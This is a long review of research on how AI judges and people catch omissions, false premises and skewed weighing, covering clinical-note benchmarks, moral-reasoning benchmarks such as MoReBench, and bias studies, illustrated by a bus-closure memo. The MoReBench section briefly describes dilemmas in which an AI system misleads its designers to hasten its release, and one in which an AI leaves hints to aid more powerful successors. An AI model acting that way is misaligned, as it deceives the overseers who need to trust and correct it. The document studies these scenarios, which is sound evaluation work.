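Organisations increasingly use a second language model, known as an LLM judge, to check what the first one wrote. There is a large gap between how well these judges catch omissions and how well they catch false statements. The most detailed evidence comes from OmissionBench, Fox and colleagues' collection of 500 pairs of clinical notes. Each pair has a sound note and a copy with one error. The copy omits a fact in 298 pairs and adds or alters one in the other 202.

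The collection was hard to build. The researchers could not use clinicians' notes from the same consultations as the standard of comparison as written, because all 98 they audited differed materially from the transcript. They therefore extracted the facts from the transcripts and used them to repair the notes. Removing a fact was also difficult, because clinical notes can state the same fact more than once. A panel of AI models accepted only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact. Most of the others failed because the fact remained somewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally.

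The main measure is paired discrimination, the share of pairs in which the judge gives the flawed note a lower score than the sound one, with ties counting as half. A judge that guessed would score 0.50. Eight versions of the judge, which differed in what they had to check, how they answered and how many times they ran, scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts. The same eight scored between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

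A real reviewer has no sound copy for comparison, so the rates for notes judged singly are more informative. One judge, whose instructions covered completeness as well as accuracy, flagged 58.7% of the notes with added or altered facts, 4.7% of those with omissions and 5.7% of the sound ones. These rates give a d′ of about 1.80 for false statements and −0.09 for omissions, so the judge could not tell a note with a missing fact from a complete one. Another judge flagged 42.3% of the notes with omissions, a higher rate than the physicians', but it also flagged 32.1% of the sound notes.

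Fox and colleagues work for Composo, a firm that sells evaluation of AI outputs, so they have a commercial interest in showing that ordinary AI judges fail and that a better method exists. However, the judge the firm uses did as badly as the others, scoring 0.89 on added or altered facts and 0.52 on omissions. It was instructed not to count omissions as errors, but removing that instruction did not improve the score. The team also released the notes and judgments for others to check.

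The size of the gap depends on the model. When Fox and colleagues ran two of the eight designs on a Gemini model, the better one scored 0.96 on false statements and 0.68 on omissions. It also flagged 19.9% of the notes with omissions and only 2.1% of the sound ones, a separation that no design achieved on the first model. Both models were allowed little or no reasoning before answering. Allowing more reasoning helped the first model find omissions but seemed to help it at least as much with false statements, so the gap did not close.

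Omissions were hardest to detect when the note still mentioned the missing fact elsewhere. The best of the eight designs scored 0.69 when every mention was gone, but 0.53 when only a secondary mention remained. A bus memo could have the same flaw if its background section noted that many night riders were carers but its list of harms left out their patients. A reader who remembered the earlier mention might feel that the memo had dealt with the patients. Fox and colleagues found no published figure for how often people catch such omissions.

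AbsenceBench, a test that Fu and colleagues published in 2025, suggests that the problem is not specific to medicine. In the test, a language model receives an original document and an edited copy and must identify what changed. According to Fox and colleagues, models found insertions with F1 scores of 86.2% to 99.5%. An F1 score combines the share of real changes that a model finds with the share of its reports that are correct. On deletions, the scores fell by an average of 56.9%, even though the models had the complete original.

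Fu and colleagues attribute this to attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each part of a text to the others. A deleted line leaves nothing for the model to relate to. When they put placeholder marks where the deleted lines had been, much of the loss disappeared. A person can compare two documents line by line, so this explanation gives no reason to expect the same difficulty in people and does not support the laboratory findings about them.

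*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in answer keys, which list every response a marker should accept. Models caught wrong answers added to a key six to seven times as often as correct answers left out. After the researchers subtracted the rate at which the models objected to sound keys, the figures were 30 percentage points for additions and 9 for omissions, or roughly three to one. The 95% interval for omissions ran from −1 to 20 points, so the models may not have detected omissions at all. Most of the paper's experiments used open models well behind today's best, so the exact figures are limited evidence about current systems.

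Chen and colleagues explain the difference much as Williams does for legal drafts, by pointing out that a reviewer looking for a missing entry has to redo the author's work. However, they found that models were much better at writing a precise rule for what belonged on a list than at producing the list, so when a short rule settles what belongs, a reviewer can apply it to each candidate in turn. Someone checking a custody brief might have such a rule for the leading cases, but nobody can mechanically apply a rule like "everyone the closure would seriously harm."

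### Errors that are present but need a context

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) found that reviewers miss some errors that are written down, not only facts that are left out. The study planted 150 errors in 30 samples of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, with one error of each of five kinds in every sample. A Claude model then reviewed the samples under four conditions that varied how much of the earlier conversation it could see.

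| Kind of planted error | Catch rate across the four kinds of review |
|---|---|
| Wrong fact | 40–50% |
| Internal contradiction | 31–37% |
| Something important missing | 13–20% |
| Wording the audience could misunderstand | 12–19% |
| Something unsuited to where people would use it | 9–18% |

As in the clinical notes, reviewers found wrong facts most easily and had trouble finding missing content. The two kinds of error at the bottom of the table were at least as hard to catch, although nothing was missing from the text. To catch them, the reviewer has to imagine a reader or a place of use that the document does not describe. Skewed weighing in the bus memo is similar. The memo states the minutes lost, but the reviewer has to imagine what a 90-minute delay means to someone travelling at three in the morning. This supports the earlier suggestion that reviewers miss errors because they have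 no expectation to compare the text with, whether or not anything is absent.

The study is weak evidence on its own. Its only author, Song, works for a company and excluded one set of results after finding that it might not be unedited model output. The records of the other runs also lack the raw model output, and Song did not test whether the differences between kinds of error were statistically significant. About seven in ten of the models' objections matched no planted error. Some of these may have pointed to real faults that were not planted, but a person would still have had to sort through the objections.

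### Why omissions can dominate what escapes

Even if reviewers catch omissions and false statements at the same rate, most of the errors they miss may be omissions, because AI outputs contain more omissions. Suppose a batch of memos has 70 omissions and 30 false statements, and reviewers catch 30% of each. They miss 49 omissions and 21 false statements. The table compares this result with those for other catch rates.

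| Omissions caught | Commissions caught | Omissions that escape | Commissions that escape | Omissions as a share of escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 49 | 21 | 70% |
| 20% | 50% | 56 | 15 | 79% |
| 30% | 90% | 49 | 3 | 94% |
| 70% | 30% | 21 | 21 | 50% |

If reviewers catch omissions and commissions at the same rate, omissions make up the same share of the escaped errors as of the original ones. If reviewers still caught only 30% of commissions, they would have to catch 70% of omissions for the two to escape in equal numbers. The third row could describe an organisation that hires excellent fact-checkers. They would cut escaped errors from 70 to 52, but nearly all of the rest would be omissions. The managers might trust the memos more, because the errors they used to notice would be gone.

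The assumed mix of errors is realistic for AI-written medical notes. Fox and colleagues cite three audits by human reviewers in which omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of errors. A fourth audit, *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025), used recordings of eight acted consultations to test seven commercial products that turn speech into notes. Omissions made up 83.8% of the errors, statements that contradicted the recording 8.3%, and inventions 7.8%.

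Most of those omissions were minor. Four doctors rated the severity of each error, and only 5.3% of omissions reached the two highest grades, compared with 18.8% of inventions and 17.6% of contradictions. But omissions were so common that they still made up 60% of the severe errors. A reviewer who checks only what is written would therefore miss most of the severe errors.

Unlike notes, which record what somebody said, the bus memo gives advice. Wu and colleagues studied AI advice in *First, Do NOHARM* (2025), using 100 real cases that primary care doctors had referred to specialists for an opinion. Experts rated whether taking or omitting each possible next step would help or harm the patient. Across 31 language models, omissions accounted for about 77% of the harmful errors. Evaluating advice this way is closer to moral review than auditing notes is, because no transcript determines what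 good advice should contain, and the standard is expert judgment.

Answer keys have a similar mix of errors. Chen and colleagues report that in a deployed system with 43,227 scored items, omissions from the keys outnumbered wrong additions by ten to one. They also point out that reviewers who only delete material leave a text with even more omissions. The Seoul physicians may have done this when they made their notes shorter and less complete.

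But these shares depend on what the auditors thought the notes should include. In a separate audit of 565 notes from three commercial products, Fox and colleagues had a panel of AI models verify each suspected error. They found 87 notes with at least one confirmed omission and 90 with only other kinds of confirmed error, so omissions appeared in about half of the faulty notes. Moral reviewers agree even less about what a text should include. Someone who counts every affected taxi driver and café owner could find hundreds of omissions in the bus memo, so the 70 to 30 split is useful only for omissions that the reviewer would accept as faults.

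### What exposes a false factual premise

Reviewers can catch a false premise by comparing it with a source or with what they already know. The OmissionBench judges had a transcript to compare with each note. Fox and colleagues also tested the best of the eight designs without a source, using MEDEC, a set of medical texts in which physicians had labelled the errors. It caught 51.3% of the 156 faulty texts and wrongly flagged 10% of the 144 sound ones. Two physicians who took the MEDEC test correctly judged whether a text contained an error 81% and 69% of the time.

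General medical knowledge was enough to reveal many of these errors, but general knowledge of transport would not show whether ridership on the night bus fell by 14% or 40%. Moral conclusions about a particular case often rest on local facts like this one, which makes them harder to check from memory than a textbook error about a drug. Expert reviewers may be especially likely to miss an error like this, because they can judge most of the memo without looking anything up.

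A reviewer checking a specific figure at least knows what to look for. In the audit of the three products, the panel confirmed 32.2% of suspected wrong doses and 24.6% of suspected fabrications, but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. Fox and colleagues attribute the differences to how objectively each kind of claim can be checked. Some of the suspicions must have been mistaken, perhaps more often for omissions. Either way, a reviewer can usually settle a suspected wrong number quickly, but a suspected omission may lead to an argument about whether the item belonged there at all.

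False premises are harder to notice when they take the form that a reader expects. In notes on telephone consultations, two of the three products recorded physical examinations that could not have taken place, presenting what the patient said as what the doctor found. Clinical notes normally have a section for examination findings, so a later reader who did not know the consultation was by telephone would have no reason to question them. The bus memo would contain a comparable error if a paragraph headed "Consultation" reported that residents supported the closure when the city had only asked its own staff what residents might think.

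A change in certainty can also create a false premise, even when almost every word is accurate. In one transcript, the doctor says "i think you've got a little contusion", and the note records a definite diagnosis. A reviewer who checks the note against the transcript will find the contusion in both. Similarly, the city's planners might write that ridership "may have fallen by as much as 40%", and the memo might report that it "fell by 40%".

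A false premise is harder to notice when a sentence presupposes it, or takes it for granted, instead of asserting it. Loftus's *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report* (1975) demonstrated this with 150 students who watched a film of a car accident. Half of them were then asked how fast a car was going when it passed the barn, although the film showed no barn. A week later, 17.3% of this group said they had seen one, compared with 2.7% of students whose question hadn't mentioned the barn. Reviewers looking for faults should do better than witnesses trying to remember, but they face the same difficulty, because a question like this draws attention to the car's speed and away from the barn.

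The bus memo could convey the false premise about ridership in several ways, and each leaves the reviewer with different work to do.

| Wording | What the reviewer has to do |
|---|---|
| "City records show that night ridership fell by 40%." | Open the records |
| "Night ridership fell by 40%." | Find out where the figure came from, then check it |
| "Given the collapse in night ridership, which daytime routes should get the buses?" | Notice that the question contains a claim, work out what the claim is, then check it |
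| "The remaining night riders would soon find another way to travel." | Ask what evidence there could be, since no record of the future exists |

The third wording is an error of commission because the false claim is in the text. For the reviewer it is closer to an omission, because the memo never presents the claim as something to check and the reviewer has to state it first. The fourth wording may do the most moral damage. It makes the loss to 300 people seem temporary, and a reviewer who asks for a source will find only that none exists, which does not show that the prediction is false.

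## Philosophers' scoring of omitted stakeholders and considerations

Reviewers have no transcript to check moral advice against. The nearest substitute is a list of the points that experts think a good analysis of the case would include, which lets a reviewer check whether each one is there. The manager may struggle to say whether anything is missing from the bus memo, but can quickly say whether it mentions the patients whom night riders care for.

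*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, October 2025) contains these lists for 1,000 moral dilemmas. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote its 23,018 criteria for judging answers. About 64% of the experts held a doctorate, and the rest had a lower degree and relevant professional experience. About 83% came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, so the lists draw on a fairly narrow range of backgrounds.

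### From a dilemma to a score

Some of the dilemmas are everyday questions, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked. Others come from the ethics literature, debating competitions and news cases, and still others put an AI system in charge of a high-stakes decision. The AI advises a person in 58.6% of the dilemmas and acts on its own in the rest. Each dilemma ends with a choice between two actions.

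The experts produced the criteria in four steps:

1. One expert wrote at least 20 criteria for the dilemma. Each had to concern a single point that most good answers would include, whichever action they recommended.
2. The expert assigned each criterion to one of five dimensions, such as identifying the relevant considerations or avoiding harmful advice.
3. The expert gave each criterion a weight between −3 and +3, excluding zero. A weight of +3 means that an answer is fundamentally flawed without the point, and −3 marks an error that makes the answer actively harmful or invalidates its reasoning.
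4. A second expert added, reworded or removed criteria, and the research team checked the result.

An AI judge then reads an answer and decides, criterion by criterion, whether the answer meets it. The score is the share of the total weight that the answer gets right:

score = 100 × (weights of positive criteria met + weights of negative criteria avoided) ÷ (sum of all weights)

Scoring uses the absolute value of each criterion's points, so avoiding a −3 error earns 3 points. Scores range from 0, for an answer that meets no positive criteria and makes every error, to 100, for one that meets every positive criterion and avoids every error.

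In one dilemma, the leader of a Himalayan expedition has to decide whether to continue to a summit where the team could collect unique medical data, even though Alex, a climber, shows early signs of altitude sickness. The list for this dilemma has 18 positive criteria, whose weights add up to 45, and two criteria weighted −3, for a total of 51. One positive criterion, weighted +3, is that turning back could jeopardise a treatment for oxygen deprivation that might save other people's lives. An otherwise perfect answer that never mentions these people scores 48 out of 51, or 94, and so does one that recommends leaving Alex behind with one colleague. The total therefore doesn't show whether an answer omitted a stakeholder or gave advice that might kill someone, so the scores for separate dimensions are more informative.

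### Safe advice with gaps

Chiu and colleagues tested 14 models on 500 of the dilemmas. They scored the final answers and the thinking traces, the text that reasoning models generate before answering. For several commercial models, the trace was only a summary of that text. The table gives the average share of criteria that the models satisfied.

| Dimension | Share of all criteria | Final answers | Thinking traces |
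|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant considerations and assumptions | 38.6% | 68.9% | 52.7% |
| Integrating considerations into a conclusion ("logical process") | 24.2% | 64.9% | 47.9% |
| Clarifying the available actions and their implications | 16.1% | 73.0% | 50.1% |
| Reasoning clearly and with support | 13.1% | 72.1% | 53.6% |
| Avoiding illegal or harmful advice | 7.9% | 85.1% | 81.1% |

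Reviewers usually see only the final answer. These figures imply that a typical final answer fails about seven of an average of 23 criteria per dilemma. Nearly three of those failures concern considerations the answer doesn't identify, and about two concern how it integrates the ones it does. Harmful advice accounts for roughly one failure in every four answers, or 4% of all failures. A reviewer who checks only for dangerous recommendations would be looking for a small share of the failures the experts found.

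The contrast in percentages is less reliable than the contrast in numbers. Both harmful-advice criteria on the expedition list describe things to avoid, so an empty answer would satisfy both. If most such criteria work this way, 85.1% is not an impressive score, because it means that models did something the experts had warned against about 15% of the time. But not all of these warnings concern danger, since one of the two on the expedition list is against claiming that either option is universally correct.

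Some of the gaps are also due to length. Claude Opus 4.1's answers averaged 2,274 characters and scored 65.5 overall, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's averaged 6,098 characters and scored 74.3. A reader might reasonably prefer the shorter answer if it lacks only a minor point.

Other omissions are harder to excuse. In one dilemma, an AI system could mislead its designers about how sophisticated its counselling software is so that they would release it sooner to people in crisis. Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking trace covers trust, transparency and how to persuade the designers, but not the system's obligations to the patients, a criterion weighted +3. The bus memo also leaves out patients, but here the prompt had mentioned people in crisis. The analysis may have stayed on the designers because the question was about deceiving them. The trace was also apparently a summary, so the full version might have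 mentioned the patients.

### Points that appear in lists but not in answers

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (June 2026), Zhu and Lazar objected that this comparison is unfair. The philosophers had to list everything a good analysis should contain, while the models only had to give their reasoning and a decision. An open-ended answer has to be selective, so a model may leave out a consideration it could have produced.

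Zhu and Lazar therefore gave models the philosophers' task of writing criteria, using 100 of the dilemmas. An AI judge checked whether each model's list for a dilemma included each of the philosophers' points. The table compares the results with the scores of open-ended answers to the same dilemmas.

| Model | Philosophers' points on the model's list (weighted) | Score of open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
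| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are newer than any model in the original test, yet their answers omitted about as much. If the lists that models produce on request are as complete as they look, most of these omissions are not due to ignorance. A model can list a consideration when asked and still leave it out of its advice. Reviewers could then recover many missing points by asking the same model for a list, and some review methods do use prompts that require a list of stakeholders.

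The results for the small models are a reason for caution. Llama 3.2 3B is a tiny model from 2024, and it seems unlikely that it identifies moral considerations almost as well as systems hundreds of times more expensive to build. Llama 3.1 8B even did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The points may be common knowledge, or the judge may have been lenient. Each list had 20 or more items, and a vague item such as "considers the effects on everyone involved" could seem to match almost any point about a particular group.

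Experimenters could separate these explanations with a control: they would give the judge a list that a model had written for a different dilemma and count how often it still found the philosophers' points there. A false-alarm rate of 5% would make the capture figures convincing, but a rate of 60% would make them much less so. Zhu and Lazar report no such control, so 89% is best read as an upper estimate.

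The judge is the same model that scored the original benchmark, and there is some evidence of its accuracy there. Chiu and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of two experts on 7,176 pairs of answers and criteria, using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The judge scored 77.2 against the experts' labels, while one expert's labels scored 74.9 against the other's. The judge was thus about as good as a second expert, but the experts often disagreed. The paper also reports a kappa of 0.75 between the experts, which is hard to reconcile with their macro-F1. When two graders say "met" equally often, kappa equals twice the macro-F1 minus 1, so a macro-F1 of 0.749 would give a kappa of about 0.5. With agreement at that level, averages over hundreds of dilemmas can still be meaningful, but a single verdict that an answer omitted a particular group is not reliable.

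### What the philosophers left out

Zhu and Lazar compared lists from 11 models with the philosophers' lists for 100 dilemmas. They found 5,748 points that only a model had listed and 2,542 that only a philosopher had, a ratio of 2.26. That is about five model-only points and two philosopher-only points per pair of lists. They had picked dilemmas in which the philosophers seemed to have the most unique points, so the ratio would probably be higher across all dilemmas.

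To decide whether a point was unique, Zhu and Lazar first used software that represents the meaning of each criterion as a list of numbers and scores the similarity of two lists, up to a maximum of 1. They treated two criteria as different in meaning if they scored below 0.70. This threshold is rough. In a separate analysis of 5,181 pairs of criteria that GPT-5.4 judged to make the same or nearly the same point, a third scored below 0.70, so the threshold alone would have counted them as different. For the 2.26 ratio, however, a point counted as unique only if it passed the similarity test and GPT-5.4 also judged it unique, which guards against the worst of these mistakes.

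The ratio is also weak evidence about stakeholders, because 63% of the models' surplus consists of what Zhu and Lazar label practical wisdom or framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion or suggesting concrete steps. Without this category and the one for epistemic humility (acknowledging uncertainty), the ratio falls to about 1.4. The philosophers made slightly more unique points than the models about consequences, harms and benefits (917 to 878), but the models made many more about deception and dignity. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some people would not count advice on how to reason as a moral consideration.

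Still, the philosophers' own essays are further evidence that they missed a good deal. To test the benchmark, Chiu and colleagues had experts write high-quality analyses of 30 dilemmas, in about 500 words each. Essays in favour of one action averaged 53 out of 100, and those in favour of the other averaged 55, which suggests that the criteria don't favour either conclusion. The models' final answers averaged 72. The essays provide a rough human comparison for those answers, though Zhu and Lazar write that there is none. The word limit explains part of the difference, but probably not all of it, since Claude Sonnet 4 scored 63 with even shorter answers.

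An expert reviewer would therefore be a poor standard of completeness. But it is unclear how many of the missing points are errors in the sense used here, because nobody asked the philosophers whether they accepted the models' extra points. Some would probably have agreed that they should have thought of a point, and others would have called it trivial.

Even a combined list can be incomplete. Biologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake mark one catch, release it, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same calculation gives a rough estimate of how many points two lists have both missed:

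estimated total = (points on list A × points on list B) ÷ points on both

Suppose a philosopher lists 20 points and a model lists 30, with 15 in common. The estimated total is 20 × 30 / 15 = 40. The two lists contain 35 different points, so about 5 are missing from both. The formula assumes the lists are independent, but obvious points tend to appear on both, and models learned partly from what philosophers have written. Both effects increase the overlap, so the true number of missing points is probably higher.

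### Broader criteria and vanishing omissions

Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the philosophers' criteria were too narrow. The benchmark's own rule is that a criterion should be something most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 judged that 44% of 11,450 criteria broke this rule and proposed broader versions, which a Gemini model reviewed. When the judge rescored 13 models' answers, their average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

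One of the philosophers' criteria for a dilemma about medication required an answer to describe the bad precedent of habitually ignoring a therapist's advice. A good answer could easily leave that out. The revised criterion only requires an answer to address the significance of the therapist's recommendation and consider the user's reasons for hesitating.

However, broader criteria also detect fewer omissions. Five models satisfied between 52% and 59% of the changed criteria before the rewriting and between 94% and 97% afterwards. A criterion that nearly every answer satisfies can't reveal much about what answers leave out. In the bus case, "mentions the patients whom night riders care for" might become "considers people who depend on the service", and the memo would then pass because it mentions the riders. The rise to 89.3 therefore comes partly from no longer penalizing omissions that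 don't matter and partly from failing to detect some that do. Separating these effects would require human reviewers to judge whether each omission was a fault.

### Finding what matters among irrelevant details

Whoever writes a dilemma chooses which facts to include, so readers usually have less to work out about what matters morally. The manager in the bus case has to work this out from timetables, budgets and ridership records. Researchers use the term "moral sensitivity" for the ability to pick out what matters morally from such material. Without it, a reviewer or a model never gets as far as weighing the right considerations.

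*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared the moral sensitivity of six models with that of people, first using 12 published dilemmas that made the relevant features obvious. Nearly 600 members of the public compared pairs of answers and chose the one that better identified the morally important features. They were not told to use any expert list. They rated four models above the human answers and the other two about level with them.

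The researchers then wrote 12 new cases without morally loaded words and surrounded the important features with irrelevant details. A similar number of raters now judged three of the six models worse than members of the public at identifying what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the largest deficit, at −0.35 log-odds, which means its answer would win about 41% of comparisons with a human answer, where 50% would be a tie. In the first experiment, the best model would have won about 58%. The reversal is statistically clear, but neither difference is large.

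The second experiment also included professional philosophers, and the raters judged the philosophers' answers no better than the public's. Philosophical training might not improve moral sensitivity, or the raters might have failed to recognize better answers. A rater who has not thought of the patients will not mark down an answer that omits them, and will see little difference between that answer and one that includes them. Expert criteria avoid this problem by specifying what the judge should look for.

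The comparison also favoured people because the researchers chose the best of several human answers to each case but took the first answer from each model. They did this in both experiments, so it can't explain the reversal. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and all the cases were about relationships between individuals, not institutions such as a transport authority.

In July 2026, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues reported more favourable results for eight newer models in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They generated 1,000 cases and made noisy versions by adding irrelevant details, short emotional stories or unrelated chat histories. Each model listed the morally relevant features of both versions, and software compared the meaning of the two lists. The noise often changed how many features a model listed, but the overall meaning of the lists stayed much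 the same.

This is good evidence that clutter doesn't easily distract current models, but it doesn't show that their lists are complete. A model that overlooked the patients in both versions would look perfectly stable, and losing one group from a long list might change its overall meaning very little. The researchers also favoured cases whose wording gave the clearest signs of a moral issue, whereas the 2025 experiment had removed loaded language. The two studies are therefore compatible. Models may cope well with distractions when the important facts come with words such as "betrayed" or "unfair", and less well without such words.

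People miss moral content in text too. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) compared three language models with nearly 700 human annotators who had labelled the moral content of more than 100,000 social media posts, news items and forum comments. The models missed moral content far less often than the annotators did. This was not simply because they flagged more texts, since they typically ranked in the top quarter of annotators for balanced accuracy, which averages the share of moral content caught with the share of other texts correctly left unflagged. The researchers had to estimate what each text contained from the annotators' labels, which often conflicted. Annotators working through large batches of short posts may also read less carefully than a reviewer with one memo. Still, reviewers who overlook moral content that is on the page are unlikely to do better at noticing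 a group that the page never mentions.

### Who is likely to be missing

None of these studies counted omissions by type of stakeholder. The evidence for each group is therefore uneven, and consists mostly of individual cases.

It is strongest for people whom a decision affects indirectly, like the patients in the bus case. Zhu and Lazar give examples of points that only the philosophers listed. In a dilemma about whether to write an article celebrating a band whose singer faces allegations of misconduct, GPT-5.4's list left out the other band members, who may be blameless. In another, an AI system considers leaving hints that would help developers build more powerful successors, and Kimi K2.5's list left out the wider public whom those systems might harm. The counts fit these examples, since philosophers made 198 unique points about institutional, social or public effects and the models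 made 135, although the models made more than twice as many unique points overall.

There is much less evidence about future people. In a dilemma about releasing cooling particles into the atmosphere, one model listed the possibility that the effects would be irreversible, which matters greatly to later generations, but the philosophers did not. This single case can't show that models are generally better at including such considerations, though it does show that experts can omit one even in a case about the climate, where one would expect them to think of it.

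The only example relevant to animals concerns a student who wants to keep a German shepherd in a university dormitory. The philosophers' list and GPT-5.4's both included the dog's welfare. But the dog is the subject of the dilemma, so the studies offer no evidence about animals that a decision affects incidentally, such as wildlife near a new road or livestock raised to supply a catering contract.

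The way experts write criteria may hide omissions of these groups. Each criterion has to be something that most good answers would include, so one about a group that most people overlook is unlikely to qualify. The second expert was also told to remove criteria that assume controversial moral claims, defined as those that many moral philosophers reject. This is a sensible way to keep one expert's opinions out of the scores, but it could remove a criterion that gives weight to insects or to people who will live in a thousand years, and an answer could then score 100 without mentioning them.

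A better test would start from the groups instead of the dilemmas. Researchers could write cases in which a decision seriously affects one group that the prompt never names, and vary whether that group is dependants, future residents or animals. They could count how often models and human reviewers mention the group, and afterwards ask the reviewers whether omitting it was a fault. Many reviewers might say that omitting animals or distant generations was not a fault. Those answers would matter as much as the counts, because reviewers who leave a group out may have forgotten it or may think it doesn't matter.

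## Reader experiments on skewed weighing and false balance

Even if someone adds the patients to the bus memo and corrects the ridership figure, the memo might still give the night riders too little weight or make lopsided evidence look evenly divided. Skewed weighing and false balance are errors of proportion, so a reviewer can confirm that every stakeholder is mentioned and every sentence is accurate without finding them.

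### The weight in the bus memo

Closing the line saves 20,000 riders 4 minutes each, or 80,000 minutes, and delays 300 night riders by 90 minutes each, or 27,000 minutes. The gain is almost three times the loss. But a reviewer might think that a minute matters more when it is part of a long delay, since most people can absorb 4 minutes without changing their plans, while a 90-minute delay can lead to someone losing a job. If each minute of the night riders' delay counts three times, the loss comes to 81,000 and narrowly outweighs the gain. The break-even weight is 80,000 ÷ 27,000, or about 2.96.

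| Rule | Gain to daytime riders | Loss to night riders | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up the minutes | 80,000 | 27,000 | Closing |
| Count each night rider's minute three times | 80,000 | 81,000 | Keeping |
| Square each person's minutes, then add | 320,000 | 2,430,000 | Keeping |
| Compare the most that any one person gains or loses | 4 | 90 | Keeping |
| Count the people on each side | 20,000 | 300 | Closing |

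The choice is easier to judge per person. There are about 67 daytime riders for every night rider, so closure would delay one person by an hour and a half to save 67 others 4 minutes each. Some reviewers would find this plainly wrong, and others would accept it.

Simple totals can be reasonably defended. A transport authority makes hundreds of these decisions, and if it always picks the largest total, most people should benefit overall across the years, including many who lose from one particular change. Choosing weights case by case also invites lobbying. But the losses may not even out, because people who work nights could lose from one decision after another. The memo gives no such defense of its weight of 1, and a reviewer who picked 3 only because it saves the line would have no better justification.

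### How models weigh interests

Skewed weighing matters more when models weigh interests differently from their users. One well-studied difference is the strength of omission bias, or leniency towards harmful inaction. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that the four models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, favoured inaction more often than the participants did, even when acting might have helped more people.

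The models also leaned towards answering "no", whichever option "no" stood for. If someone asked such a model whether to close the night line, and then whether to keep it, it could answer "no" both times. In a second study with reworded dilemmas, the models' answers still depended on the wording, while those of 474 new participants stayed fairly stable. Both biases also appeared with everyday stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly.

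Cheung and colleagues traced the biases to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. The chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had both biases, but the version without that training had neither. Maier told Dolan that people's ratings of individual answers, which companies commonly use to train chatbots, are not enough to detect such biases. Rating is a simple kind of review, and the raters seem to have approved answers that looked fine individually but were inconsistent as a set.

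*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows why a reader who sees only one answer would miss the bias. It uses 218 dilemmas, each written in two versions with the same two possible outcomes but opposite defaults. In one dilemma, you owe money to a relative who has become successful while you are struggling. In the first version, you decide whether to start the repayment. In the second, you have already scheduled the transfer and decide whether to cancel it. A model that answers "no" both times keeps the money in the first version and repays it in the second. The paper counts this as omission bias, two "yes" answers as action bias, and one of each as consistent. The table shows the results for some of the eight models tested, with the rates that coin tosses would produce.

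| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| Coin tosses | 25% | 25% | 50% |

The smaller Gemma model was less consistent than random guessing. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least omission bias but the most action bias, so it was inconsistent in more than a quarter of the pairs. Five other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, answered "no" to both versions in 6% to 25% of pairs.

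These rates are probably higher than for ordinary dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues kept only dilemmas that divided a panel of five AI personas, each instructed to reason from a different moral theory. The eight models' average rate of omission bias was 30% on these dilemmas and about 17% on a random sample from the full pool. The models had to answer without reasoning first, and the study had no human group for comparison.

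Answering "no" twice is not always a mistake. In one version of another pair, a friend waits for your word before putting down an injured deer, and in the other, the friend will do it unless you stop them. Someone who thinks intervening needs a stronger justification than standing back could defend refusing both times. That defence is harder to make for the debt, because the promise is the same whether or not the bank has its instructions.

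A reviewer who sees only one version can't tell a considered "no" from a habitual one without asking the reversed question separately. Lee and colleagues tried asking the model to imagine the reversed question instead, but the average rate of omission bias rose. Having the model state a moral principle before answering lowered the rate but produced more pairs with two "yes" answers.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how models weigh one person against another. The researchers had nine models choose which of two patients should receive a kidney, and compared the choices with those of people in earlier studies. When the patients differed in only one respect, the models mostly agreed with people in preferring the younger patient or the lighter drinker. They agreed less about dependents. Most people favoured the patient with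 more dependents, but Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer.

Another experiment used eight patients who were young or old, rare or frequent drinkers, and either healthy or in remission from skin cancer. Each of 289 people chose between the two patients in all 28 possible pairs. People generally put age first, but they might still pick an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whatever else differed. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker.

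Among these eight patients, such a rule gives one attribute unlimited weight. Many reviewers would reject the rule if someone stated it, but they can detect it only across many choices, because preferring the younger patient is reasonable in many of the pairs.

Dickerson and colleagues also used cases from a study of unstable moral preferences. The models closely matched people when one patient was better in every respect, but often departed from the majority in trade-offs that divide people. Compared with people, they gave more weight to the years of life a transplant would add and the hours the patient would work afterwards, and less to waiting time and obesity. Disagreeing with a majority is not in itself skewed weighing, and some reviewers would side with the models. But a hospital that followed such a model might adopt priorities that its patients don't share and nobody chose.

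Far more reviewers would object to the weights that Xu, Zhu and Yan report. In 50,400 trials with dilemmas about people with different protected attributes, such as race or disability, all nine models tested had significant biases. Which groups a model favoured depended on the model and the dilemma.

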